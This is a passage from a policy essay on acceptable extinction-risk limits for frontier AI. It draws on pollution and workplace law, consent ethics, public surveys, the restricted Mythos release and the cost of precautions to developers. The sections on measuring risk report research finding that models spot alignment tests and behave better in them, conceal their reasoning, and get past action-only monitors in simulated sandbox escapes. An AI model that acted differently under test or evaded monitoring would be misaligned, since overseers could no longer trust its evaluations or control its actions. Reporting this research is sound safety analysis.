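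This reasoning exposes a weakness in safe-level rules. If other dangers carried a 5% chance of extinction this century and AI would cut that to 1%, accepting a 2% risk from AI would lower the total to about 3%. A rule based only on the risk from AI would forbid this trade and leave people in more danger. But Aaronson's argument holds only if AI would reduce the other dangers that much and a slower, safer approach could not do the same. The evidence for these two assumptions is no better than the evidence about the risk from AI.

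Häggström warns mainly that such a limit, like the ones Jones calculates, cannot apply to each release separately, because the risks from a company's successive models and its competitors' models add up.

| Chance of extinction allowed per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1% |

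At 2% each, humanity's chance of survival falls below half with the thirty-fifth release.

The table assumes that the risks are independent, which may not be true. The 2% might reflect doubt about whether models of a certain kind are dangerous at all. In that case, a safe first release would be good evidence that similar models are safe, and the total would grow much more slowly. That evidence weakens as models become more capable, because new abilities may bring dangers that could not have appeared in earlier models.

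An overall limit also needs an authority to divide it among developers. A company that released one model with a 2% risk would use up the whole allowance. Under air quality law, the standard covers all polluters together, and each state divides the required reductions among them. Frontier AI has no equivalent authority, and a worldwide limit on extinction risk would need one that covered every country with a leading developer.

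### The difficulty of measuring the risk

The main objection to all these limits is that nobody can tell whether a model meets them. Safety tests cannot include an actual catastrophe, and showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of trials. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, in conditions like those of real use.

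When engineers in other industries can't test for a risk, they often calculate it. A 1975 study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into the smaller failures that could cause it, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They can't do that for general-purpose AI, because people use it in an open-ended range of settings and its mistakes can be hard to notice. The paper also finds no consensus about which methods of modelling AI risk are the best available.

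Combining several guesses increases the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. If an attack has five stages and an expert could be wrong by a factor of three about each, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. If the estimate were one in a million, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 243 million.

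The developers' own assessments are much less precise than that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour driven by goals the company did not intend. It called severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely". If a model did have this problem, the company thought it "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. If, purely for illustration, the first phrase means a 1% chance and the second means 60%, the chance that a model is severely misaligned and those measures fail is 0.4%, which is 4,000 times one in a million. Not every such failure would end in extinction, but a developer can't use judgements this coarse to show that a model meets a limit of one in a million.

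Such assessments also depend on safeguards working as the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company had belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident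 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe, but that reason stops applying as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The security blog's commentary adds that models already scored too well on the company's best task-based tests of this ability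 for those tests to measure further progress.

Tests also reveal less if a model can recognise them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may behave more safely when it detects a test, which undermines tests for deception in particular. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety, though it does not prove that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere. Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence of danger.

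A developer can also monitor a model after release, often by having another AI system read its written reasoning and check its actions. AISI found that this is getting harder too. Recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These experiments tested what models could do when instructed, so they provide little evidence of what a model would attempt unprompted. But a developer needs monitoring most when its other evidence has failed to reveal a problem. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are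 weakening "faster than we anticipated".

### How limits on toxic air pollutants stalled

A regulator that has to enforce a safe level it cannot identify may end up enforcing very little. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one with "an ample margin of safety". Many of these substances cause cancer, and scientists could not find a harmless dose. Read literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed factories across several major industries. The agency mostly put off the decision, and in twenty years it listed eight pollutants and set limits for seven.

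One of the seven was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. The agency based its limit largely on what the available technology could achieve, and an environmental group sued. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency must first decide what level was safe without considering cost, and could consider cost only in setting a further margin of safety. The court also said that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk.

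In 1990 Congress named 189 pollutants itself and told the agency to first set limits based on the best-performing plants, leaving the one-in-a-million review until later. By 2004 the agency had done this for 174 kinds of industrial source, though it issued most of the limits late.

For twenty years, the stricter standard probably protected people less than a weaker one would have. The same could happen with AI. If honest enforcement would shut down the leading developers, regulators might delay their decisions or accept optimistic risk estimates. They could instead follow the 1990 law and demand the best available safeguards first, then review the remaining risk. But a review of cancer risk can prevent most of the deaths even if it comes years later, while an AI model might cause a catastrophe before its review.

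The delay harmed the public because factories could keep emitting a pollutant until the agency limited it. Under pesticide law, by contrast, food with a residue is illegal until the agency has set a limit for that residue or exempted it, so the manufacturer loses sales if the decision is slow. The science is uncertain in both cases, but only the pesticide manufacturer has a reason to resolve the uncertainty quickly.

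### Who should bear the uncertainty

Defenders of a strict limit want frontier AI to be regulated the way pesticides are. Häggström judges the current risk of extinction to be well above 10%. He accepts that others may disagree, but argues that developers should have to show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. On this view, the lack of a reliable estimate is a reason not to deploy a model.

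Courts have sometimes accepted similar reasoning. Keating cites *Hercules, Inc. v. EPA*, a case about toxic discharges into water, in which nobody could estimate the chance of harm. The court still required a margin of safety to protect people from "incompletely understood dangers" as well as familiar ones. In the benzene case, by contrast, Stevens made OSHA prove that the risk was significant.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the limit on risk is one in a million and credible estimates for a new model range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The release goes ahead if the regulator has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, but waits if the developer has to prove that it doesn't.

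There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It profits from the release, it knows most about the model, and nobody can reverse a catastrophe if the developer's risk estimate is wrong. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harms, and extinction is the extreme case. This burden could also ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from studying new dangers, because companies would have to study them before releasing a model.

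A limit on risk would give developers a strong reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person estimates how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack and another estimates how much it helps them obtain the materials. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to influence the final estimate in favour of a release.

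A more serious objection is that no developer could meet the burden, so the rule would amount to a ban. Scientists have run dangerous experiments on incomplete evidence before. Some physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's report on the model said it was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but also called for more research.

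Neither decision caused a disaster, but the physicists had better evidence. They could calculate from known physics how a nuclear reaction would spread through air, and other scientists could check the result. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a more capable model will behave, so they have to rely on tests, which are becoming less reliable.

Even so, a developer could meet the burden for some models by showing that they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic. For a stronger model, the developer would need evidence about safeguards or alignment that convinced independent reviewers, and METR did not find Anthropic's evidence adequate to rule out misalignment. If the rule also covered training and internal use, a developer would have to pause scaling once its models became too capable for the first argument and it had nothing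 to replace that argument, even if the pause would bankrupt the company.

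## The case for confining risk to those who accept it or gain from it

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to rise. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. The driver asks whether to try it, and the passenger declines.

Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster, and both the possible benefits and the possible losses were far larger than in the taxi. Altman had also asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks these differences gave Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver had.

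A risk can be unacceptable even if no harm follows, so the lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the release was an acceptable risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, most people would still say the engineer acted wrongly.

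A numerical limit on risk cannot explain why the taxi driver should ask the passenger before making the jump. A passenger could reasonably object to a driver who made the jump without asking at odds of 1 in 100,000, and later take a bigger risk on a motorcycle. Three rules might explain the difference. A consent rule would let a developer endanger only people who agree to it. Hansson would also allow a risk that is part of a fair social arrangement that benefits each person endangered. Scanlon, who devised the example of the technician trapped during a broadcast, would ask whether the developer could justify the risk to each person individually.

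### Asking everyone

Under the consent rule in medicine, doctors explain the risks of an operation and the patient can refuse it. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that people have proposed extending this rule to new technologies. The rule works in medicine because an operation mainly affects one person, who can refuse without stopping anyone else's treatment.

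If a technology could be used only with the consent of everyone it puts at risk, anyone in a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, because every car slightly raises the risk of being run over. The drivers could forbid their neighbours to heat their houses with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". For a risk that falls on the whole world, near-unanimity wouldn't be enough, because even if only one person in a million refused to accept a release, 8,000 people would have refused.

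Häggström accepts this difficulty. Giving everyone a veto would stop large projects and the technological progress that has made societies rich. But if people have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Philosophers sometimes replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, asking what people would agree to if they were choosing society's rules in advance. Hansson doubts that they would agree on anything, because people handle uncertainty differently. A very cautious person would reject any release whose worst outcome was extinction, while someone who weighed the odds might accept it for a large enough benefit. To get a unanimous answer, a philosopher has to assume that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and that assumption then determines the answer. In Jones's results, a modest change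 in one assumption about preferences was enough to move the acceptable risk from 33% to 2%.

### Elections and surveys

Häggström rejects an individual veto, but he thinks AI companies need collective consent to go ahead. They would need it even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because their plans would transform work and most other parts of life. He thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

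A majority vote also exposes the minority to the risk, so it isn't consent in the medical sense. Yet democracies legitimately impose many risks on people who voted against the measures that create them, such as a higher speed limit or a new airport. Voters can also remove a government that chose badly, but they couldn't do so if its choice had caused human extinction.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years at OpenAI to argue that companies should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for any decision that risks disaster. At the very least, they should involve people who have no money or power at stake. If secrecy is a concern, Saunders suggests, a company can ask about hypothetical situations before they arise. When OpenAI was drafting its first framework for dangerous capabilities, a senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release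 a model at the highest level of risk. The company then promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk, but it let the chief executive decide whether a model had become safe enough. Experts outside the companies also seem to want wider involvement. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set the thresholds.

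Surveys give some idea of what the public would authorise. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 933 Australians directly about trade-offs.

| Question, as Noetel describes it | Result |
|---|---|
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years? | Half would not |
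| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect it to be |

If a catastrophe meant certain death, a person with 40 years left to live who accepted the 1% risk would lose about five months of life expectancy and gain nearly 20 years from the benefits. Half the respondents still refused. They may have been thinking of everyone else who would die, doubted the benefits, or objected to anyone making such a bet on their behalf. The result also suggests that the public is about evenly divided, so a vote might not settle the matter.

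The question about delay was based on the assumption that waiting would cut the risk tenfold, which nobody can promise. The aviation question is harder to interpret. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, but passengers choose to fly. A release with the same chance of killing everyone would carry about 267 expected deaths, and the people exposed would not have chosen the risk.

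Small changes in a question can also produce very different majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters recruited through opt-in online panels. When asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. But when the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban. The ban is similar to the delay that 82% supported, so many people apparently support such a condition in principle but prefer something milder when they have the option.

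Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. These surveys are good evidence that the public has not embraced the risk, though they provide little evidence of exactly how much risk it would accept.

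Elections don't yet show that the public accepts the risk either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Politicians who win on housing or immigration therefore have no mandate on extinction. Many voters had also heard little about the danger, so their earlier silence can't count as informed agreement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe such as 10% or 20%.

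Even a well-informed American election would leave most of the problem unsolved. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and their votes can much more plausibly authorise a company to endanger Americans than to endanger Indians or Nigerians.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson tries to keep what is attractive about consent without giving everyone a veto. He begins with a right not to be endangered by other people and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to someone else isn't enough, because that would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey, and the rule would therefore ban almost all driving.

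Hansson's solution is to consider exchanges of risk. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when two people each live beside a factory that makes products the other uses. Hansson would therefore allow people to impose a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. He adds that the system must be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside society.

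Frontier AI fits poorly with justifying risk as an exchange. Drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, but only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so the public has no comparable risk to impose in return. Developers could reply that people receive useful models instead. Hansson's rule allows that kind of exchange, provided that every person who bears the risk benefits overall and gets a fair share of the gains.

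Suppose a release gives each person in the world a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and produces $60 billion of benefits, the figure used earlier for the altered AI industry. Shared equally among eight billion people, the benefits come to $7.50 each. At the American figure of $14.2 million per life, the risk costs each person $1,420, and a benefit of $7.50 would justify a risk of only about 1 in 1.9 million. The risk far outweighs the benefit even with equal sharing, and in reality the benefits would go disproportionately to shareholders and paying customers.

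Medical benefits could change the result, but they would reach people unevenly. A ten-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. To offset the risk it imposes on that child within a year, the model would have to eliminate that chance entirely. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year, it would only need to reduce the chance by one part in 500. The child might benefit more later in life. But a developer who cited the average person's gain would be using the reasoning Hansson rejects, in which one person's benefit can offset another's risk.

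The rule is also vague about what counts as the system. If it means modern technology as a whole, almost everyone alive is better off with it, and a developer could cite the benefits of vaccines and electric lights to justify a very dangerous release. It seems more reasonable to compare the world with the release to the world without it. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail before anyone can apply it. Even so, it would require a developer to show why a particular person should bear the risk, whereas a cost-benefit standard requires showing that the risk is worth taking.

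### Before the event or after it

Scanlon's contractualism also requires a justification to each person. Roughly, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. Contractualists weigh complaints one person at a time, as Waisman does with workers and consumers. The theory leaves open when to compare these complaints, and the timing can determine whether a risky action is wrong.

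Some contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. If an AI release gives everyone some benefit and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the benefit is worth more to each person than the risk, then on this view nobody has a reasonable complaint. Parents accept this reasoning when they have a child vaccinated despite a tiny chance of a fatal reaction.

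If the deaths would be independent of one another, like rare reactions to a drug, about 800,000 people would almost certainly die. A contractualist who judges after the event imagines facing one of those people, or their family. The developer could say that the gamble had been in that person's interest at the time. But the developer knew that hundreds of thousands of people would die, just not which ones. Had it known their names, few people would accept the release for the sake of better software. On this view, not knowing who will die shouldn't make the deaths easier to justify.

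Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory shows how far the approaches can diverge. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If complaints are judged before the event, the repairman's is by far the strongest, so the manager should release the gas, even though about ten neighbours will probably die. But each dead neighbour's complaint is as strong as a dead repairman's would be if complaints are judged afterwards. Judging before the event therefore favours spreading a danger thinly over many people, and a danger to the whole world is spread as widely as possible.

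If we judge risks after the event and consider only the worst result, no one could drive to a pharmacy to buy migraine medicine, because any car journey might kill someone. Contractualists can avoid this problem by discounting a complaint by the chance that anyone will end up having it. This gives a sensible answer in the migraine case, but discounting gives strange answers about catastrophes.

| Possible result of the release | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint, judged before | Strongest complaint, judged after |
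|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 risk of death | Near-certain death |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills everyone | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 risk of death | 1 in 10,000 risk of death |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people at random | 100 | 1 in 80 million risk of death | 1 in 10,000 risk of death |

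The release that might kill everyone is no worse than the one that kills 800,000 people in scattered accidents if we judge them before the event, and it is much easier to justify if we judge them afterward with the discount, because there will probably be no victims at all. The after-the-event approach also treats an event that kills a million people like one that kills everyone, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of 8,000. Most people would surely think extinction is the worst of the three results. Contractualists can't explain this by comparing one person with another, and this weakness led Waisman to count total well-being as well.

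### Paying, warning or moving the people at risk

Regulators developed the feasibility standard largely for people who have some relationship with the company that endangers them. A mill can in principle pay its workers more for dusty jobs, warn them about brown lung, examine their chests, and move anyone who shows symptoms to less dusty work. The workers' consent is far from perfect, because they need the wages, but they can take another job if they find one, and their union could ask OSHA for a stricter limit.

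A frontier developer has this kind of relationship with its employees and customers, and can put warnings in their contracts. It has no contract with a farmer who might die in an engineered pandemic, and the farmer has nowhere safer to go. American pollution law does apply feasibility tests to factories whose neighbours never agreed to the risk. But those neighbours know which factory is responsible, and can complain to a local council, sue or, at considerable cost, move away.

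A developer could not realistically buy everyone's consent in advance. At $1,420 each, paying eight billion people to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk would cost about $11.4 trillion, more than a hundred times the yearly revenue of the hypothetical AI industry, and some people would refuse at any price.

This weakens the case for requiring companies to reduce risk only as far as they can afford. When regulators leave a worker with a serious risk because the mill can't afford to remove it, other measures can still make the worker's position more acceptable. People outside an AI company have no such measures to rely on, so they bear the full risk that the feasibility standard leaves in place.

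### What a restricted release can confine

A developer that can't ask everyone at risk for consent may still be able to limit who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access at first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They used the model to scan their own code and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

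Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Restricting access helps with this danger because the risk depends heavily on how many people use the model and who they are. If one person in a million would use the model for a devastating attack, 100 million members of the public would include about 100 such people. The expected number among 5,000 employees of the selected organisations would be 0.005, and careful vetting should reduce it further.

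The restriction also spread some benefits beyond the users, because when a company repairs a flaw in common software, everyone who relies on that software becomes safer. In this respect the April release came closer to Hansson's rule than an ordinary commercial launch would have, because most of the people whom a misused model might have harmed also stood to gain from its use.

But the gains depended on who had access, and the public had no say in that. In June the US government issued an export order that shut down other versions of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. European hospitals and power stations were no less exposed to attackers than before. The model's developer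 had chosen the first beneficiaries, and the US government, which Europeans don't elect, then helped decide which of them could keep using it.

The confinement was also brief. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that on about 10 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for wider use with some safeguards. By October its public models were blocking most cybersecurity work, and vetted professionals could apply for three levels of fuller access. The restricted period therefore gave defenders a head start of about two months, which helped with any flaw they repaired in time but did little for an organisation outside the programme that didn't know its systems had a flaw.

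A developer also cannot treat such a period as equivalent to a medical trial. A drug trial confines most of the danger to volunteers, and it reveals harms in the people who took the drug. A trial of an AI model can reveal common failures and weak safeguards, which is a good reason to hold one. But a catastrophe during the trial would kill people who never volunteered for it, and a few thousand users are too few to show that such an event is rare enough.

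Restricting the number of users protects least against loss of control. A model that could escape from 100 million users' computers might also escape from one partner's, or from the developer's own during testing. Confining that risk would have to start with the decision to train the model, before it had any customers.

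## What precautions would cost frontier developers

Not training a model is probably the most expensive precaution a frontier developer can take, while testing a finished model is among the cheapest. Under a feasibility standard, a developer can refuse either one only if the cost would threaten the industry's survival. Outsiders could hardly check such a claim until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering, adding third-quarter results a week later.

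### How profitable the developers are

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company explained that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

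OSHA's first screen compares compliance costs with 1% of revenue and 10% of profit. For Anthropic, the revenue threshold would be $170 million a quarter. The profit threshold depends on which measure of profit the regulator uses.

| Measure, July to September 2026 | Anthropic's result | 10% of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion | No profit |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | No profit |
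| Operating result without the donation charges | Profit of $1.4 billion | $143 million |
| Adjusted operating result, which also leaves out stock-based pay | Profit of $2.5 billion | $254 million |

The net loss is the least useful of these figures because, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grows as the notes become more valuable, so it doesn't show that the company is running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

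OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the company told investors its revenue had grown by nearly 50% in three months. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the losses as adjusted, which usually means they exclude some costs, so the full loss may be larger.

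Even OpenAI's revenue is hard to establish. In October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The 1% threshold would be $700 million a year on the earlier figure, $500 million on the later one and $400 million if a regulator multiplied third-quarter revenue by four. Regulators often have to rely on an industry's own figures, as OSHA did with the cotton mills.

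### The price of each precaution

The estimates below multiply third-quarter revenue by four, which gives about $68 billion a year for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Many of the other inputs are assumptions, and most are deliberately high, so that the estimates favor the claim that precautions are commercially infeasible.

Testing and outside evaluation would cost a developer $300 million a year if it paid for 200 specialists, including its own staff and outside evaluators, at $1 million each and spent $100 million on computing for tests. A team of 200 would be large, equal to about 4% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. The cost is 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.8% of OpenAI's. It would have to more than double to reach the 1% threshold at Anthropic.

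Anthropic filters misuse with Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers against written rules about dangerous content. The company reported in early 2025 that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that went on answering customers, a 23.7% overhead would cost $1.3 billion a quarter, which is 11.5% of revenue and more than the company's operating profit for the quarter.

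A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 cut the overhead to about 1%. It runs a check that uses little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. On the same assumptions, it would cost $56 million a quarter, or 0.5% of revenue. A precaution that looked unaffordable became a trivial expense in about a year, so a regulator that had studied the first version and accepted that the precaution was infeasible would soon have been wrong. Courts hoped for this kind of improvement when they let OSHA set limits that no company had yet met.

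Filters also block some useful answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version of its filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary exam questions in chemistry but 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes but need more computing power. A developer with many customers in chemistry would lose more from such errors than one that mostly sells coding tools.

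Stricter checks on customers might cost more than the filters. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Many of those violations may have had nothing to do with catastrophic harm, and turning the customers away would also have saved computing power. A loss of this size fails the 1% screen, but a developer could hardly argue that it needs revenue from customers who break its own rules.

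Protecting model weights from theft requires isolated computers, tight limits on which employees can reach the weights, and constant monitoring. Suppose this takes 300 specialists at $1 million each a year, plus $400 million a year for equipment and secure buildings. If the restrictions also waste 5% of everyone else's time, that adds $265 million for 5,300 employees at $1 million each. The total is about $1 billion a year, which is 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue and 2.5% of OpenAI's. Keeping out the best-funded government hackers may be impossible for now at any price, but that would make it technologically infeasible, not commercially infeasible.

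A developer that delays a new model by two or three months keeps selling its existing ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay had prevented all of that growth, it would have cost $5.4 billion, or 8% of a year's revenue. A two-month delay would have cost about $3.6 billion. These are probably overestimates, because some of the growth would have come from existing models.

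The three-month delay would have increased the company's operating loss from $0.6 billion to $6.0 billion if its costs had still risen as they did. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover a loss of that size every quarter for six years. In November it raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

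Delaying every model by three months would cost more, because the company would always be selling the previous quarter's product. Over the year to September 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion. A permanent three-month lag would have cost it the difference, $15.6 billion, over that year. Even with the lag, its revenue in the final quarter would have been $11.6 billion, more than eight times the figure a year earlier.

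Some evidence also comes from a real delay, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two months from April 2026. In the quarter that included those months, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and it moved from an operating loss of about $1.7 billion to a $974 million profit. This shows that a leading developer can hold back its strongest model for a couple of months and still prosper, although Anthropic might have earned even more by selling the model to everyone.

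A pause in scaling might save money at first. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter because it didn't have enough. If it had stopped a large training run, it could have used some of those chips to serve customers and rented less. Each 20% cut in that short-term computing would have saved $1 billion. The pause would cost money later, when the next model was delayed. Such a pause could come soon. Rijo reports a warning in the amended prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which could trigger extra safety rules.

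The cost of withholding a finished model is lost future revenue, because the developer has already paid to build it. If Anthropic's revenue would grow by 20% a quarter with new models and not at all without them, withholding every new model for a year would cost it $41 billion. If it instead withheld one model and had a safer replacement ready after six months, it would lose about $11 billion.

The table compares these costs with Anthropic's revenue and its adjusted operating profit, which would be about $10 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

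| Precaution | Estimated cost over a year | Share of revenue | Share of adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and outside evaluation | $0.3 billion | 0.4% | 3% |
| Filters, 2026 version | $0.3 billion | 0.5% | 3% |
| Filters, 2025 version | $7.8 billion | 11.5% | 77% |
| Stronger security | $1 billion | 1.5% | 10% |
| One delay of three months | $5.4 billion | 8% | 53% |
| No new models for a year | $41 billion | 61% | 407% |

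Testing and the newer filters pass the screen, security narrowly fails it, and the delay fails by a wide margin. By these measures, the delay resembles the stricter chromium limit that OSHA rejected, which would have taken 65% of electroplaters' profit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because electroplaters had no $146.6 billion reserve to draw on.

OSHA would next ask whether the industry could raise its prices. Anthropic could pay for testing, the newer filters and security by charging 2.4% more. However, Nolan reports that recent price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of the third quarter's total. A company that can give up that much to win customers can afford those three precautions. But the cuts also suggest that Anthropic would struggle to raise prices unless its rivals did the same.

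### Judging affordability without profits

OpenAI spends roughly $2 for every $1 it earns. If the profit part of the screen were applied literally, OpenAI could not afford anything, including the safety staff it already has. But the same $1.6 billion a year for testing, filters and security would add less than 4% to its operating loss of about $44 billion a year. OpenAI survives because investors expect large profits later, and a small increase in the loss is unlikely to change their minds.

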